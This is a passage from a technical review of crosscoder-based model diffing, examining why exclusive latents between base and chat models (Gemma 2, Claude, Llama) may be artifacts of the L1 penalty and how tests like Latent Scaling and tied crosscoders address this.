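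Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of exclusive latents and picked the most interesting, but two of their examples are very similar. A base-exclusive latent seemed to fire when the assistant starts to respond to an instruction, and a chat-exclusive latent fired at the end of an instruction, often just before the assistant starts to respond. The two models can evidently have similar kinds of exclusive latents even when they have different numbers of them.

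### Removing the chat transcripts

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested whether the training text could explain the similar numbers. A crosscoder that compares a base model with an assistant is often trained on many chat transcripts. The base model also has to represent who is speaking in them and how an assistant would reply, so both sides might have many chatbot latents merely because the researchers chose so much chat.

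Training a crosscoder on pretraining text without any chat transcripts reduced the total number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but did not make the split between the two models any less equal. In the Gemma results, about half of the text was chat in both projects, and the counts were lopsided. A large share of chat transcripts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for symmetry.

Researchers hope that the exclusive latents will show how chat training changed the model, but about four in five remained when the crosscoder was trained without chat transcripts. Some of these could still have been about conversation, because pretraining text contains interviews, forum answers and other dialogue. They may also not have been the same latents, because a second training run can divide up the activations differently. Reading them would show whether they were about conversation and whether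 they matched the original latents.

### A common pool of features

Lindsey and colleagues had suggested that fine-tuning might adjust chatbot features instead of replacing them. For example, a base model may have a feature for an assistant refusing a request. After fine-tuning, a similar feature may also respond to the harmful request that comes before the refusal. Both models would then have a refusal feature, but the two would fire on different sets of tokens.

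Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a second toy model to imitate this. Its generator draws all features from a common pool, so none are exclusive to one model. Each feature has a co-activation probability, which sets how often it fires in both models together. A feature with a probability of 1 always fires in both, and a feature with a probability of 0 fires in each model independently. The crosscoder still represented the features with low co-activation probabilities as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for both models.

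This happens because a latent has only one strength per token. Here are two features on six tokens, with invented firings. Both have the same direction in A as in B, and a 1 means that the feature is active with strength 1:

| Feature and model | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French in A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French in B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
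| Refusal in A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One shared latent represents French perfectly. A shared latent for refusal would have to fire on tokens 2, 4, 5 and 6, and each time it would write refusal into a model where refusal is absent. The best it can do with equal decoder vectors is to fire at half strength, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 in each model, or 2 over the four tokens. The L1 penalty is 4 × 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 4λ. Two exclusive latents, one firing on tokens 2 and 5 and the other on tokens 4 and 6, leave no error at all, and their penalty is also 4λ. (I have ignored the slight undershoot that the penalty causes in both cases.)

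Using two exclusive latents here is therefore correct, provided that the crosscoder has room for them. They are mirror latents for a feature that both models have, so it is a mistake to read them as two features that each belong to only one model.

Most real features would presumably fire together on some tokens and separately on others. Minder and colleagues work through this case by adding a seventh token on which refusal fires in both models. The most readable dictionary would have three latents for refusal, with a shared one for token 7 and one exclusive latent per model for the rest. Two exclusive latents that both fire on token 7 give the same reconstruction and the same penalty of 6λ. Since this takes one latent fewer, a crosscoder that is short of latents should learn these two instead, and the shared latent disappears from the diff. BatchTopK instead favors the version with three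 latents because it counts active latents, and that version has five activations over these tokens while the version with two has six.

### Equal numbers by construction

The second toy model is weaker evidence than it may seem. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues already knew the pattern they wanted to reproduce, and they describe the model as a crude mock-up. As they describe it, the generator also treats the two models alike, so every feature that the crosscoder splits should add one latent to each side. The equal numbers are therefore close to an assumption of the toy model. The experiment does show that features with low co-activation come out as exclusive, which makes differences in timing a possible cause of the symmetry in Claude, but it does not show that they are the actual cause.

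Timing differences can also be one-sided. Suppose fine-tuning only widens the use of refusal, so that it fires on tokens 4 and 6 in base model B but on tokens 2, 4, 5 and 6 in chat model A. One exact solution has a shared latent for tokens 4 and 6 and a chat-exclusive latent for tokens 2 and 5. Another has a base-exclusive latent for tokens 4 and 6 and a chat-exclusive latent for all four tokens. The first solution adds an exclusive latent only to the chat model, while the second adds one to each model. The L1 penalty is 6λ for both, but BatchTopK favors the first because it has four firings instead of six.

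A reader commenting on the work of Kissane and colleagues suggested how the opposite imbalance, an excess of base-exclusive latents, could arise. If fine-tuning makes a feature active all the time in the chat model, it no longer varies with the base model's version. The crosscoder can then represent the chat model's version as part of the constant vector added to every reconstruction. This would leave a base-exclusive latent with no chat-exclusive counterpart, even though the chat model uses the feature more than the base model does.

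Fine-tuning can thus produce equal or unequal numbers of exclusive latents, depending on how it changes the timing. This explanation is flexible enough to fit both Claude and Gemma, so direct evidence of mirror latents would help to test it.

### Counting mirror latents

Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. They compared the chat decoder vector of every chat-only latent with the base decoder vector of every base-only latent and found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

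They then checked whether the two latents in each pair fired on the same tokens. They took the tokens on which at least one latent fired strongly, meaning above 70% of the highest value reached by either, and scored each pair by the share of these tokens on which the other latent stayed below 30%. A score of 0 means the two never fire apart in this way, and a score of 1 means they never fire strongly together. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired together. Other pairs overlapped substantially.

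Both kinds of mirror latents therefore exist in a real pair of models. Some fire in different contexts, as in the second toy model. Others fire together, which looks like the false exclusivity that the L1 penalty allows.

But even if no latent belongs to more than one pair, the 109 pairs cover under 8% of the 1,437 base-only latents and under 4% of the 3,176 chat-only ones. Removing them would only raise the ratio of chat-only to base-only latents from 2.2 to 2.3. The cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 is strict, and fine-tuning may well turn a feature's direction by more than that allows. Counting pairs at several thresholds would show how many this one misses.

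The BatchTopK crosscoder can have even fewer mirror latents. It has only 5 base-only latents, so if each has at most one partner, at least 129 of its 134 chat-only latents have none. One-sided widening doesn't explain these either, because each chat-only latent it produces should have a shared latent pointing in nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues searched both the shared and base-only latents and found no match with a similarity above 0.9. Many of Gemma's chat-only latents may therefore represent something that the base model lacks or represents quite differently, which is consistent with there being far more chat-only than base-only latents.

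A crosscoder that reserves a fixed number of latents for each model cannot provide this kind of evidence, because the researcher sets the counts. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found, on synthetic data, that a group reserved for one model can contain concepts that both models share.

### Blue and green

To explain the similarity between the two exclusive groups, Aranguri proposed in *Tied Crosscoder* (2025) that fine-tuning changes which features occur together within a model. The same concept would then fire at different times in the base and chat models, so the crosscoder would need two exclusive latents for it, one for each model.

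To test this in a real language model, Aranguri fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. Each passage was cut off just before the word "blue" or "green". One copy, no-swap, learned to predict the correct colour on 1,000 passages of each kind. The other, half-swap, trained on the same number of each, but half had the wrong colour as the answer. Aranguri then used a standard crosscoder to compare the two copies on 40,000 passages for each colour, with the original colours in place, repeated up to a total of 60 million tokens.

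The crosscoder learned one latent exclusive to no-swap and one exclusive to half-swap, and each promoted "blue" and "green" among its top three predictions. Their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so they were mirror latents by the standard of Minder and colleagues.

A strength of this comparison is that both copies were trained to predict colours, so any difference between them should come from the swapped answers and not from fine-tuning itself. Real diffs, however, compare a fine-tuned model with its original. When Aranguri compared half-swap with the original Gemma, the crosscoder again had an exclusive blue-and-green latent for half-swap, but none for Gemma. Instead, it had a shared blue-and-green latent, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the exclusive one.

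This is the one-sided solution described above, in which a shared latent covers the common uses and an exclusive latent covers the new ones. It shows that an exclusive latent doesn't have to represent a new concept. But it suggests that the two models should get different numbers of exclusive latents, not similar ones, because the pair that most resembles a base model and its chat version gave unequal numbers.

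It is also unclear why linking blue and green should produce mirror latents. Suppose the blue feature is (1, 0), the green feature is (0, 1), and half-swap represents either colour as the mixture (0.5, 0.5). Two shared latents would then be enough. The blue latent would write (1, 0) to no-swap and (0.5, 0.5) to half-swap, and the green latent would write (0, 1) to no-swap and (0.5, 0.5) to half-swap. Each latent's decoder vector would have length 1 for no-swap and about 0.71 for half-swap, which gives a relative decoder norm of 0.59 for no-swap, well within the shared range.

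The latent exclusive to no-swap also promoted both colours, although that copy never learned to mix them. Perhaps the two latents stand for "a colour word comes next", with somewhat different timing in the two models. Comparing no-swap with the original Gemma would show whether practice with colours produces an exclusive latent even when all the answers are correct. Repeating the experiment with other pairs of words would also help, since each comparison rests on one or two hand-picked latents. The cut-offs were also loose, since latents counted as exclusive below 0.3 or above 0.7.

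### Harmful requests and refusals

The blue and green experiment imposed a new link between features. Aranguri also looked for a link that ordinary chat training might have created between harmful text and refusal. People on the internet answer some harmful questions and refuse to answer some harmless ones, so a base model links harmful text to refusal only loosely. A chat model that learns to refuse harmful requests should link them more tightly.

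This test used Gemma 2 9B and its chat version, each with an existing SAE of 16,384 latents. For each model, one list contained the latents with higher total activation on 84 prompts that invite the reply "I cannot" than on 84 that invite "Yes". A second list contained the latents more active on 250 harmful prompts than on 250 harmless ones. Aranguri divided the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap was about 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model, so refusal and harm were more closely linked after fine-tuning, as predicted.

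The overlap also depends on how long the lists are. If each list contained a random fraction p of the latents, the expected overlap would be about p/(2 − p), which is 0.19 when p is 32% and 0.39 when p is 56%. The doubling could therefore come from longer lists in the chat model, without any special link between harm and refusal. The lists may well have been long, because a latent joined a list for any excess in its total activation, however small. Reporting the lists' lengths would address this objection, as would a control with two unrelated topics, whose overlap should not rise.

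Even a perfect result here would support only one part of the explanation, that chat training changes which features occur together. The test involves no crosscoder, so it can't connect that change to exclusive latents.

### Nearest neighbours

Aranguri also tested how isolated exclusive latents are within a standard crosscoder. For each chat-exclusive latent, Aranguri searched the shared and base-exclusive latents for the base decoder vector most similar to that latent's chat decoder vector. For comparison, Aranguri ran the same search for shared latents, matching each one's chat decoder vector against the base decoder vectors of all other latents. The exclusive latents had closer neighbours than the shared latents, and the result was the same with the two models' roles reversed.

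Aranguri concludes that exclusive latents are less exclusive than shared ones. This is fair if an "exclusive" latent is one that no other latent resembles. A shared latent already covers its concept in both models, so a near-copy would be redundant. A truly exclusive latent should also have no near-copy in the other model, so finding one suggests that the concept exists in both models.

The result does not show how many of the neighbours are mirror latents. A close neighbour that is a shared latent, as in the comparison of half-swap with the original Gemma, does not add to the other model's count of exclusive latents. The test could help explain why the two counts are similar only if shared and base-exclusive neighbours were counted separately.

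Density, or how often a latent fires, could also produce some of the effect. Exclusive latents tend to fire often, and latents that fire often may point in more generic directions, which would bring them closer to other latents regardless of what they represent. Comparing each exclusive latent with shared latents of the same density would control for this.

### Three latents with tied directions

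If differences in timing are the problem, a crosscoder could represent them explicitly. In Aranguri's tied crosscoder, latents come in groups of three, which share one decoder vector per model. With A as the chat model and B as the base model, group i has a shared strength sᵢ, a chat strength aᵢ and a base strength bᵢ, and the reconstructions are

x̂ᴬ = Σᵢ (sᵢ + aᵢ) dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Σᵢ (sᵢ + bᵢ) dᵢᴮ

One such group would be enough to represent refusal in the table above. The chat latent would fire on tokens 2 and 5, the base latent on tokens 4 and 6, and the shared latent on any token where refusal fires in both models. A reader of the diff would see one concept that the two models use differently, whereas an ordinary crosscoder shows two unrelated exclusive latents.

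Since the ordinary L1 penalty has no preference for the shared latent, Aranguri multiplies the penalty for the chat and base latents by a factor η, which is greater than 1:

λ Σᵢ [sᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) + η (aᵢ ‖dᵢᴬ‖ + bᵢ ‖dᵢᴮ‖)]

With η at 2 and decoder vectors of length one, a concept that fires at strength 1 in both models adds a penalty of 2λ if the shared latent represents it, and 4λ if two exclusive latents do, one for each model. Training should therefore use the shared latent when the concept fires on the same inputs in both models.

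Aranguri trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 250 million tokens from the Pile and chat transcripts. For each group, the ratio of tokens on which the chat latent fires to tokens on which the shared latent fires measures how much the chat model uses the concept on its own. The groups with the highest ratios mostly had clear subjects, including recognising instructions, refusing to answer, offering help and writing lists of steps.

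In one group, the chat latent fired when the assistant refused a user's request, and the base latent fired on refusals in questions and answers from the Pile. In another group, the chat latent also fired on refusals, but the base latent fired on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that chat training built the assistant's refusals partly from kinds of caution already represented in the base model. Aranguri found no interpretable connection when he instead matched interpretable exclusive latents from a standard crosscoder to the base latents with the most similar directions.

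The chat and base latents were also more monosemantic, by inspection, than the exclusive latents of a standard crosscoder. But Aranguri points out that the tied design has about twice as many parameters as a standard crosscoder with 16,384 latents, so some of the improvement may come from its size.

The tied crosscoder also measures something close to the co-activation probability in the second toy model. In the first refusal group, the chat latent fired about a fifth as often as the shared latent, so refusal fired in the chat model alone on at most one in six of the tokens where either latent was active. This co-activation is much higher than the level that produced exclusive latents in the toy model. However, the measurement depends on η, because doubling the penalty for separate firing makes refusal appear to fire at the same time in both models more often than it does.

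In Aranguri's experiments, in every group whose chat latent fired, the shared latent fired on more tokens. This would mean that the chat model has no entirely new concepts, which seems to conflict with the many chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder that had no close match in the base model. But the two decoder vectors in a group can point in different directions, so a group can combine a chat concept with a base concept that only sometimes accompanies it. Aranguri notes that a larger η encourages the crosscoder to combine disparate concepts, and suspects that a smaller η might reveal some new latents. These experiments used only η = 2.

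### Tests of the competing explanations

The main evidence for mirror latents comes from Gemma, where the counts are unequal, whereas the equal counts were found in Anthropic's models. Nobody has reported running Minder and colleagues' pairing test on Claude. If fine-tuning happened to create and destroy equal numbers of features, most of Claude's exclusive latents should have no partner on the other side. If the L1 penalty split shared features, the partners should fire on the same tokens. If the two models use shared features at different times, the partners should fire on different tokens. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents on the two sides fire in similar contexts, but that could mean on the same token or at different points in a conversation.

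One observation from Claude does favour differences in timing. The two models still had similar numbers of exclusive latents after Mishra-Sharma and colleagues added designated shared latents. A designated latent writes to both models whenever it fires, so it should replace a pair of exclusive latents that fire together, but not a pair that fires at different times. However, the designated latents made up only a small part of the dictionary, so the crosscoder could still have split many less common shared features. A BatchTopK crosscoder on the same models would be a better test because BatchTopK discourages such splits throughout the dictionary. If the numbers were still similar, the L1 penalty would probably not be the cause.

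A still simpler control is to train an L1 crosscoder on two identical copies of one model. The copies have the same features, which fire on the same tokens, so any exclusive latents would be artifacts of the crosscoder. Their number would give a baseline to subtract from the count for two different models.

The second toy model also needs a harder test. Researchers could use a tied crosscoder, at several values of η, to estimate how often Gemma's features fire in both models and how often in only one, then generate synthetic activations with those frequencies. An ordinary L1 crosscoder trained on these activations should find more than twice as many exclusive latents for the chat model as for the base model, without anyone tuning the generator to produce that result.

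## Misattributed latents in Gemma 2 2B and the three-peaked histogram

A histogram of the relative decoder norms in a real diff has three peaks. The tallest, at 0.5, is for shared latents, and the smaller ones at each end are for latents exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got the same three peaks from their first toy model, where they had planted features that only one model has. That looks like good evidence that the end peaks in a real diff contain such features too.

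Minder and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) dispute this reading. They argue that in a real crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty, most latents in the chat model's peak represent things the base model also has, and that the clean separation into three groups is an artifact of the loss.

The two findings are compatible. In the toy model, planted exclusive features lead to three peaks. Interpreting a real diff requires the reverse, that three peaks imply exclusive features. This inference fails if the same loss also produces three peaks from two models that differ only by degree. Every feature in the first toy model was either shared or exclusive. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could set the features' relative magnitudes, but they don't describe a run in which many features are strong in one model and weak in the other, as fine-tuning might well produce.

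### Complete Shrinkage

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a latent look exclusive. In Complete Shrinkage, a feature contributes less to the base model than to the chat model, and the penalty pushes its base decoder vector to zero.

Take one latent that fires at strength f, and let r be the correct length for its base decoder vector. If the vector has the right direction but length b, it leaves a squared error of f²(r − b)² and adds λfb to the penalty. The sum is lowest where its slope is zero:

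−2f²(r − b) + λf = 0, so b = r − λ/(2f)

If this value is negative, the best length is zero. The chat decoder vector shrinks by the same amount, but its length stays above zero if the feature is strong in the chat model.

With λ = 1 and f = 1.25, each vector loses 0.4. The table shows what happens to features whose correct length is 1 in the chat model and anything from 1 to 0 in the base model. The scores are on the scale of Minder and colleagues, where a latent counts as chat-only from 0.9 upwards:

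| Correct base length | Learned base length | Learned chat length | Score from correct lengths | Score from learned lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Four of the six features get the chat-only label, but only two should. If the correct base lengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 52% of the features would get the label when only 20% should, and 40% would be at exactly 1. So a crosscoder can produce a peak even when the differences vary smoothly.

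Shrinkage can't produce the middle peak, because it moves every feature away from 0.5 unless the feature is equally strong in both models. The tall peak of shared latents is therefore probably real evidence that the two models are alike, but the end peaks are doubtful.

The loss from shrinkage is λ/(2f), so it is largest for features that fire weakly. At f = 5 each vector would lose only 0.1, and the feature with a correct base length of 0.4 would score 0.83, well below the score of a chat-only feature.

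Minder and colleagues use half the length of each model's error in their loss instead of the squared error. With this loss, the same derivation gives a reduction of 2λ‖ε‖/f, where ‖ε‖ is the length of the base model's error. Their λ was 0.041, so the base vector goes to zero when the latent's contribution to the base activation is shorter than about 8% of that error.

This threshold can matter because the errors are large. The L1 crosscoder leaves about 16% of the variance in the base activations unexplained, so a typical error is about 0.4 times as long as the activation, measured from the average activation. The threshold is then about 3% of the activation's length. If 100 active latents contributed equally to the explained part, at right angles to one another, each contribution would be about 9% of that length. By this rough estimate, which is not from the paper, a latent could contribute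 a third as much to the base model as a typical latent does and still lose its base vector entirely.

### Latent Decoupling

The second problem is Latent Decoupling, where the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model but uses other latents to do it. The French latent that split into two in the synthetic pair worked out by hand was an instance. Minder and colleagues give the general version. Let latent j fire at strength α with decoder vectors dᴬ for the chat model and dᴮ for the base model. Replace it with two latents that also fire at α:

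| Latent | Chat vector | Base vector | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| j | dᴬ | dᴮ | λα(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖) |
| p | 0 | dᴮ | λα‖dᴮ‖ |
| q | dᴬ | 0 | λα‖dᴬ‖ |

Together, p and q write αdᴬ to the chat model and αdᴮ to the base model, exactly as j did, and their penalties add up to j's penalty. This holds for any lengths and directions of the two vectors. Latent q now has a score of 1, although the concept is present in both models.

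Complete Shrinkage lowers the loss, so training should produce it wherever a feature is weak enough in one model. Latent Decoupling in this simple form leaves the loss unchanged, so we can't predict from the formula how often it will happen. It becomes advantageous when latents are scarce and a concept fires partly at different times in the two models, as in the seven-token refusal example.

Several base latents, rather than a single partner like p, can together reconstruct the concept in the base model, without any of them pointing in the same direction as q. The 109 mirror pairs in Gemma therefore cover only the most recognisable form of Latent Decoupling.

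### Latent Scaling

To find misattributed latents, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only latent and measures how well its chat decoder vector explains the base model's activations. Over many tokens t, with strengths fₜ, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σₜ ‖β fₜ dᴬ − xₜᴮ‖²

This is ordinary least squares, with the solution

β = Σₜ fₜ (dᴬ · xₜᴮ) / (‖dᴬ‖² Σₜ fₜ²)

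They compute the same quantity with the chat model's activations and divide the base fit by the chat fit. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it explains both models equally well.

Real ratios are rarely exactly zero, because features overlap. In the synthetic pair worked out by hand, only model A had the refusal feature, with direction (0.6, −0.8). On the token with French at 2 and refusal at 1, the activations were (2.6, −0.8) in A and (2, 0) in B. The fit is 2.2 for A and 1.2 for B, a ratio of 0.55, even though B has no refusal feature, because the French direction points partly the same way. If refusal fired on ten tokens and French fired with it on only one of them, with nothing else active, the ratio would fall to 1.2/11.2, or about 0.11. A feature that often fires with the latent can therefore keep the ratio well above zero,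 or make it negative if it points the opposite way.

The ratio alone doesn't distinguish between the two problems. But the crosscoder divides each base activation into a reconstruction and an error, and the test applies to each part. If Complete Shrinkage removed the base vector, the concept should remain in the error, so the error ratio will be high. If Latent Decoupling occurred, other latents have already reconstructed the concept, so the reconstruction ratio will be high.

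The test measures the base model only along the chat model's direction. If fine-tuning rotated a feature by 90 degrees without changing when it fires, the base fit would be about zero and the latent would pass as specific to the chat model, even though both models have the concept. The latents that pass may therefore include concepts that the base model represents differently, though latents that fail are still good candidates for misattribution.

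### Which chat-only latents survive

Minder and colleagues trained their two Gemma crosscoders on activations from layer 13 of 26, using 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million of chat transcripts. They adjusted both so that about 100 latents were active per token, then computed the ratios for the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents on 50 million tokens. They used a sample of shared latents as a reference for concepts present in both models.

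Many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, a sign of Latent Decoupling. Error ratios reached about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. The researchers call a latent chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents did not meet both criteria.

The reported ranks of a few individual latents allow a rough estimate of how many passed. A latent with an error ratio of 0.197 had the 404th smallest ratio by absolute value, so only about 400 latents can have been below 0.2, apart from any with strongly negative ratios. Some of these may have failed the other test, so at most about one in eight chat-only latents was chat-specific.

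The same kind of arithmetic gives at least 125 out of 134 for the BatchTopK crosscoder. The low error ratios fit the theory, because BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a decoder vector and so does not push it to zero.

The 0.9 threshold is stricter for a crosscoder that doesn't shrink its decoder vectors, so the BatchTopK crosscoder's low count of chat-only latents doesn't mean it missed most of the 400. When Minder and colleagues instead took the 3,176 most chat-sided latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, more of them passed than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold they tried. Decoder norms also predicted the ratios well, with a correlation of 0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio.

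A stricter cut-off on decoder norms wouldn't have helped in the L1 crosscoder, because the norms gave little indication of which latents had the lowest error ratios. Of the five interpretable L1 latents that Minder and colleagues describe in detail, four were in the least exclusive fifth of the chat-only group by norm, including one for questions about Gemma's own identity and one for requests beyond its knowledge.

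The problem isn't limited to one training run, because it also appears in the L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained on the same models. By the cut-offs used here, that crosscoder has 265 chat-only latents. About 18% of them had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents, and only 1% were within the central 50%. Their error ratios were even higher than in the larger crosscoder. Complete Shrinkage may therefore be the more common fault, at least in the smaller crosscoder.

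The latents that failed were also harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B describe each latent from examples, then tested whether the description could be used to tell new examples from similar text that did not activate the latent. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, those with the highest ratios scored much worse than the rest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same at all ratios.

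### The same two models without the end peaks

Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK removed more than 95% of the exclusive latents on each side, even though both crosscoders used the same models, layer and text. The size of the histogram's end peaks evidently depends on the training rule at least as much as on the models.

BatchTopK is also biased towards latents that help both models, so it could miss real exclusive features. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting the strongest latents separately for each model. The new crosscoder had more chat-only latents, as expected, which made the end peak larger. But the extra latents were more affected by Latent Decoupling, and the total number of latents that passed the test for being chat-specific did not rise.

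Latent Scaling examines latents that already look chat-only, so it can reject false ones but can't recover a chat feature that the crosscoder has merged into a shared latent. In a toy model, researchers can detect such misses by counting the planted exclusive features that never appear.

### Turning a base model into a chat model

If a latent belongs only to the chat model, adding it to the base model's activation should make the result behave more like the chat model. Minder and colleagues tested this on 512 conversations by adding the chat-side contributions of chosen latents to the base activation, using the method described earlier for the difference SAE. They measured the remaining gap to the chat model's predictions with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

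Using all their latents, both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the beginning, where the two models differ most. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured as much of the difference in behaviour as the BatchTopK one, but the two distributed this information differently among their latents.

The researchers took 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, ranked them, and compared the top half with the bottom half. With BatchTopK, ranking by decoder norm worked. The top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half by norm did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes did worse. But ranking the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling identified a half that closed nearly as much of the gap as BatchTopK's top half. The L1 crosscoder's end peak did contain useful latents, but they were mixed with a larger number that did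 little.

This is good evidence against using L1 norms to measure exclusivity, because the test measures the model's output and doesn't depend on the ratios. It is weaker evidence about what the successful latents represent. The researchers also replaced the base activations with the chat model's own on template tokens alone, without any crosscoder, and this closed the gap as well as the most chat-specific half of the latents did, or slightly better. Most latents with low ratios fire mainly on those tokens, so a latent could do well by supplying whatever the chat model computes at the start of a turn, which a base model that never learned the template mostly lacks. Repeating the comparison with the latents switched off on template tokens would show how much they contribute elsewhere.

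Some individual latents do seem to carry specific content. One BatchTopK latent fires on requests for harmful instructions. When the researchers added it to the prompt "How do I make cheese?", Gemma's reply opened with a refusal to give instructions and a mention of safety precautions, then gave some general information. Adding a second latent, for stereotypes, produced a warning about harmful stereotypes instead, but only at five times the latent's normal maximum strength.

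### Llama 3 and other fine-tuned models

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The L1 crosscoders had 1,844 and 2,442 latents labelled chat-only, and in both models many of these had high ratios. When they compared equal numbers of latents from each crosscoder, more of the BatchTopK latents again passed. They saw similar effects in models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning for reasoning and for medical knowledge, so the problem isn't confined to chat training.

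The base and chat versions of Llama represent some template tokens very differently, so the researchers replaced several of them with plain characters such as "####". The misattribution remained, so unfamiliar template tokens are probably not the cause.

The BatchTopK crosscoders were also better at reconstruction, which complicates all these comparisons. They explained about 81.5% of the variance in both Llama models, against about 76.5% for L1, and 87.6% in Gemma, against 84.4%. A better reconstruction leaves less of everything in the error. Dividing by the chat model's fit should cancel some of this advantage, but it would be cleaner to compare crosscoders with equal errors than with equal numbers of active latents.

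### The spread of cosine similarities

The toy model also agreed with real diffs on the cosine similarity between each shared latent's two decoder vectors. In the Claude diff, most of these similarities were near 1, with a long tail that reached below zero. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret the latents in the tail as features that both models have but use differently.

Their toy model also produced a spread of similarities. When they increased the rotations between the two models' versions of each shared feature, the spread moved further down, which they take as reinforcing their interpretation. This shows that a crosscoder can detect a rotation that exists. But the researchers put the rotations in by hand, so the toy model illustrates their interpretation without testing whether something else causes the tail in Claude.

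Noise is one alternative explanation. If training adds an independent random error to each decoder vector, the similarity falls to about 0.9 when the errors are a third as long as the true direction, and to 0.5 when they are equally long. Rare latents would be most affected, because training has to estimate their directions from few examples. But noise alone can't easily explain clearly negative similarities in a space with thousands of dimensions.

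A low similarity can also come from joining two unrelated features. Suppose one feature exists only in the chat model, another exists only in the base model, and the two usually fire on the same tokens. A single latent can represent both, with one decoder vector for each. Its decoder norms will make it look shared, but the similarity between the two vectors will often be near zero. The L1 penalty is the same for one joint latent as for two separate ones, by the arithmetic of Latent Decoupling in reverse. Under BatchTopK, the joint latent has an advantage because it uses one active slot instead of two.

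Results from Gemma hint that this happens. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a similarity above 0.9. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% did, which leaves more than 24,000 shared latents below that level. Both crosscoders were trained on the same models, so the difference must come from the training rule and not from how much the models' features are rotated. If joint latents are the reason, BatchTopK makes some exclusive features look shared, which is the opposite of L1's mistake. Minder and colleagues focus on chat-only latents and leave the shared ones largely unexplored.

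Steering could help distinguish these cases. If both vectors represent one feature, adding the latent's chat vector to the chat model and its base vector to the base model should have similar effects on the text. If the latent joins two features, the effects should differ. A vector that is mostly noise should have little recognisable effect.

### A pair with no exclusive features

In the toy model, the exclusive features were real, and an L1 crosscoder placed latents for them in the end peaks, in proportions that followed the true proportions. The method can therefore find exclusive features where they exist, which no experiment on Gemma can establish. Measuring how often it finds exclusive features that don't exist requires a pair of models without any.

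This is easy to arrange in a toy model. A researcher would give both models every feature, but vary how strong each feature is in model B, from as strong as in model A to a small fraction of that. If Complete Shrinkage is enough to explain Gemma's chat-only peak, an L1 crosscoder trained on this pair should produce a peak at A's end of the histogram, and a BatchTopK crosscoder should not. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't report this experiment. Their co-activation toy model comes closest, since it produced exclusive latents from a shared pool of features. But those features fired at different times in the two models, so the models did differ.

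Two identical copies of a real model, suggested above as a baseline for the symmetry, would test only part of the problem. No feature is weaker in one copy than in the other, so Complete Shrinkage would affect both copies equally, and any exclusive latents would have to come from Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues start the crosscoder's two halves, one for each model, with the same weights. On identical activations, those halves would receive identical updates and stay identical, so the crosscoder would have no exclusive latents, even if the loss tolerates them. The baseline works only if the two halves start from different random weights.

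To test Complete Shrinkage on real activations, one could use a single model's activations as A and make B by scaling their components along a few dozen chosen directions to 30%. An existing SAE could supply the directions. Every feature would then be present in both A and B, and a latent along one of the weakened directions should score about 0.85, which is below the chat-only threshold. If an L1 crosscoder places any of these latents at 1, the penalty would be the cause.

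## A crosscoder designed on synthetic data and tried on Llama and Qwen

In an ordinary crosscoder, training determines which latents write to only one model, and researchers identify them afterwards with a cutoff on relative decoder norm. The dedicated-feature crosscoder (DFC), which Jiralerspong and Bricken published in February 2026, instead reserves a fixed number of latents for each model before training. They compared it with two other designs on synthetic activations, then used it to diff real models with different architectures.

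### Three fixed groups of latents

Shared latents in a DFC have a decoder vector for each model, as usual. An A-only latent has a decoder vector for model A, and its vector for model B is fixed at zero. A B-only latent is the reverse. The reconstructions are

x̂ᴬ = Σ(shared) fᵢ dᵢᴬ + Σ(A-only) fᵢ dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Σ(shared) fᵢ dᵢᴮ + Σ(B-only) fᵢ dᵢᴮ

The reserved groups are meant to counter the bias towards shared features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described. An A-only latent can't help reconstruct B's activations, so using it to represent a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error only for A.

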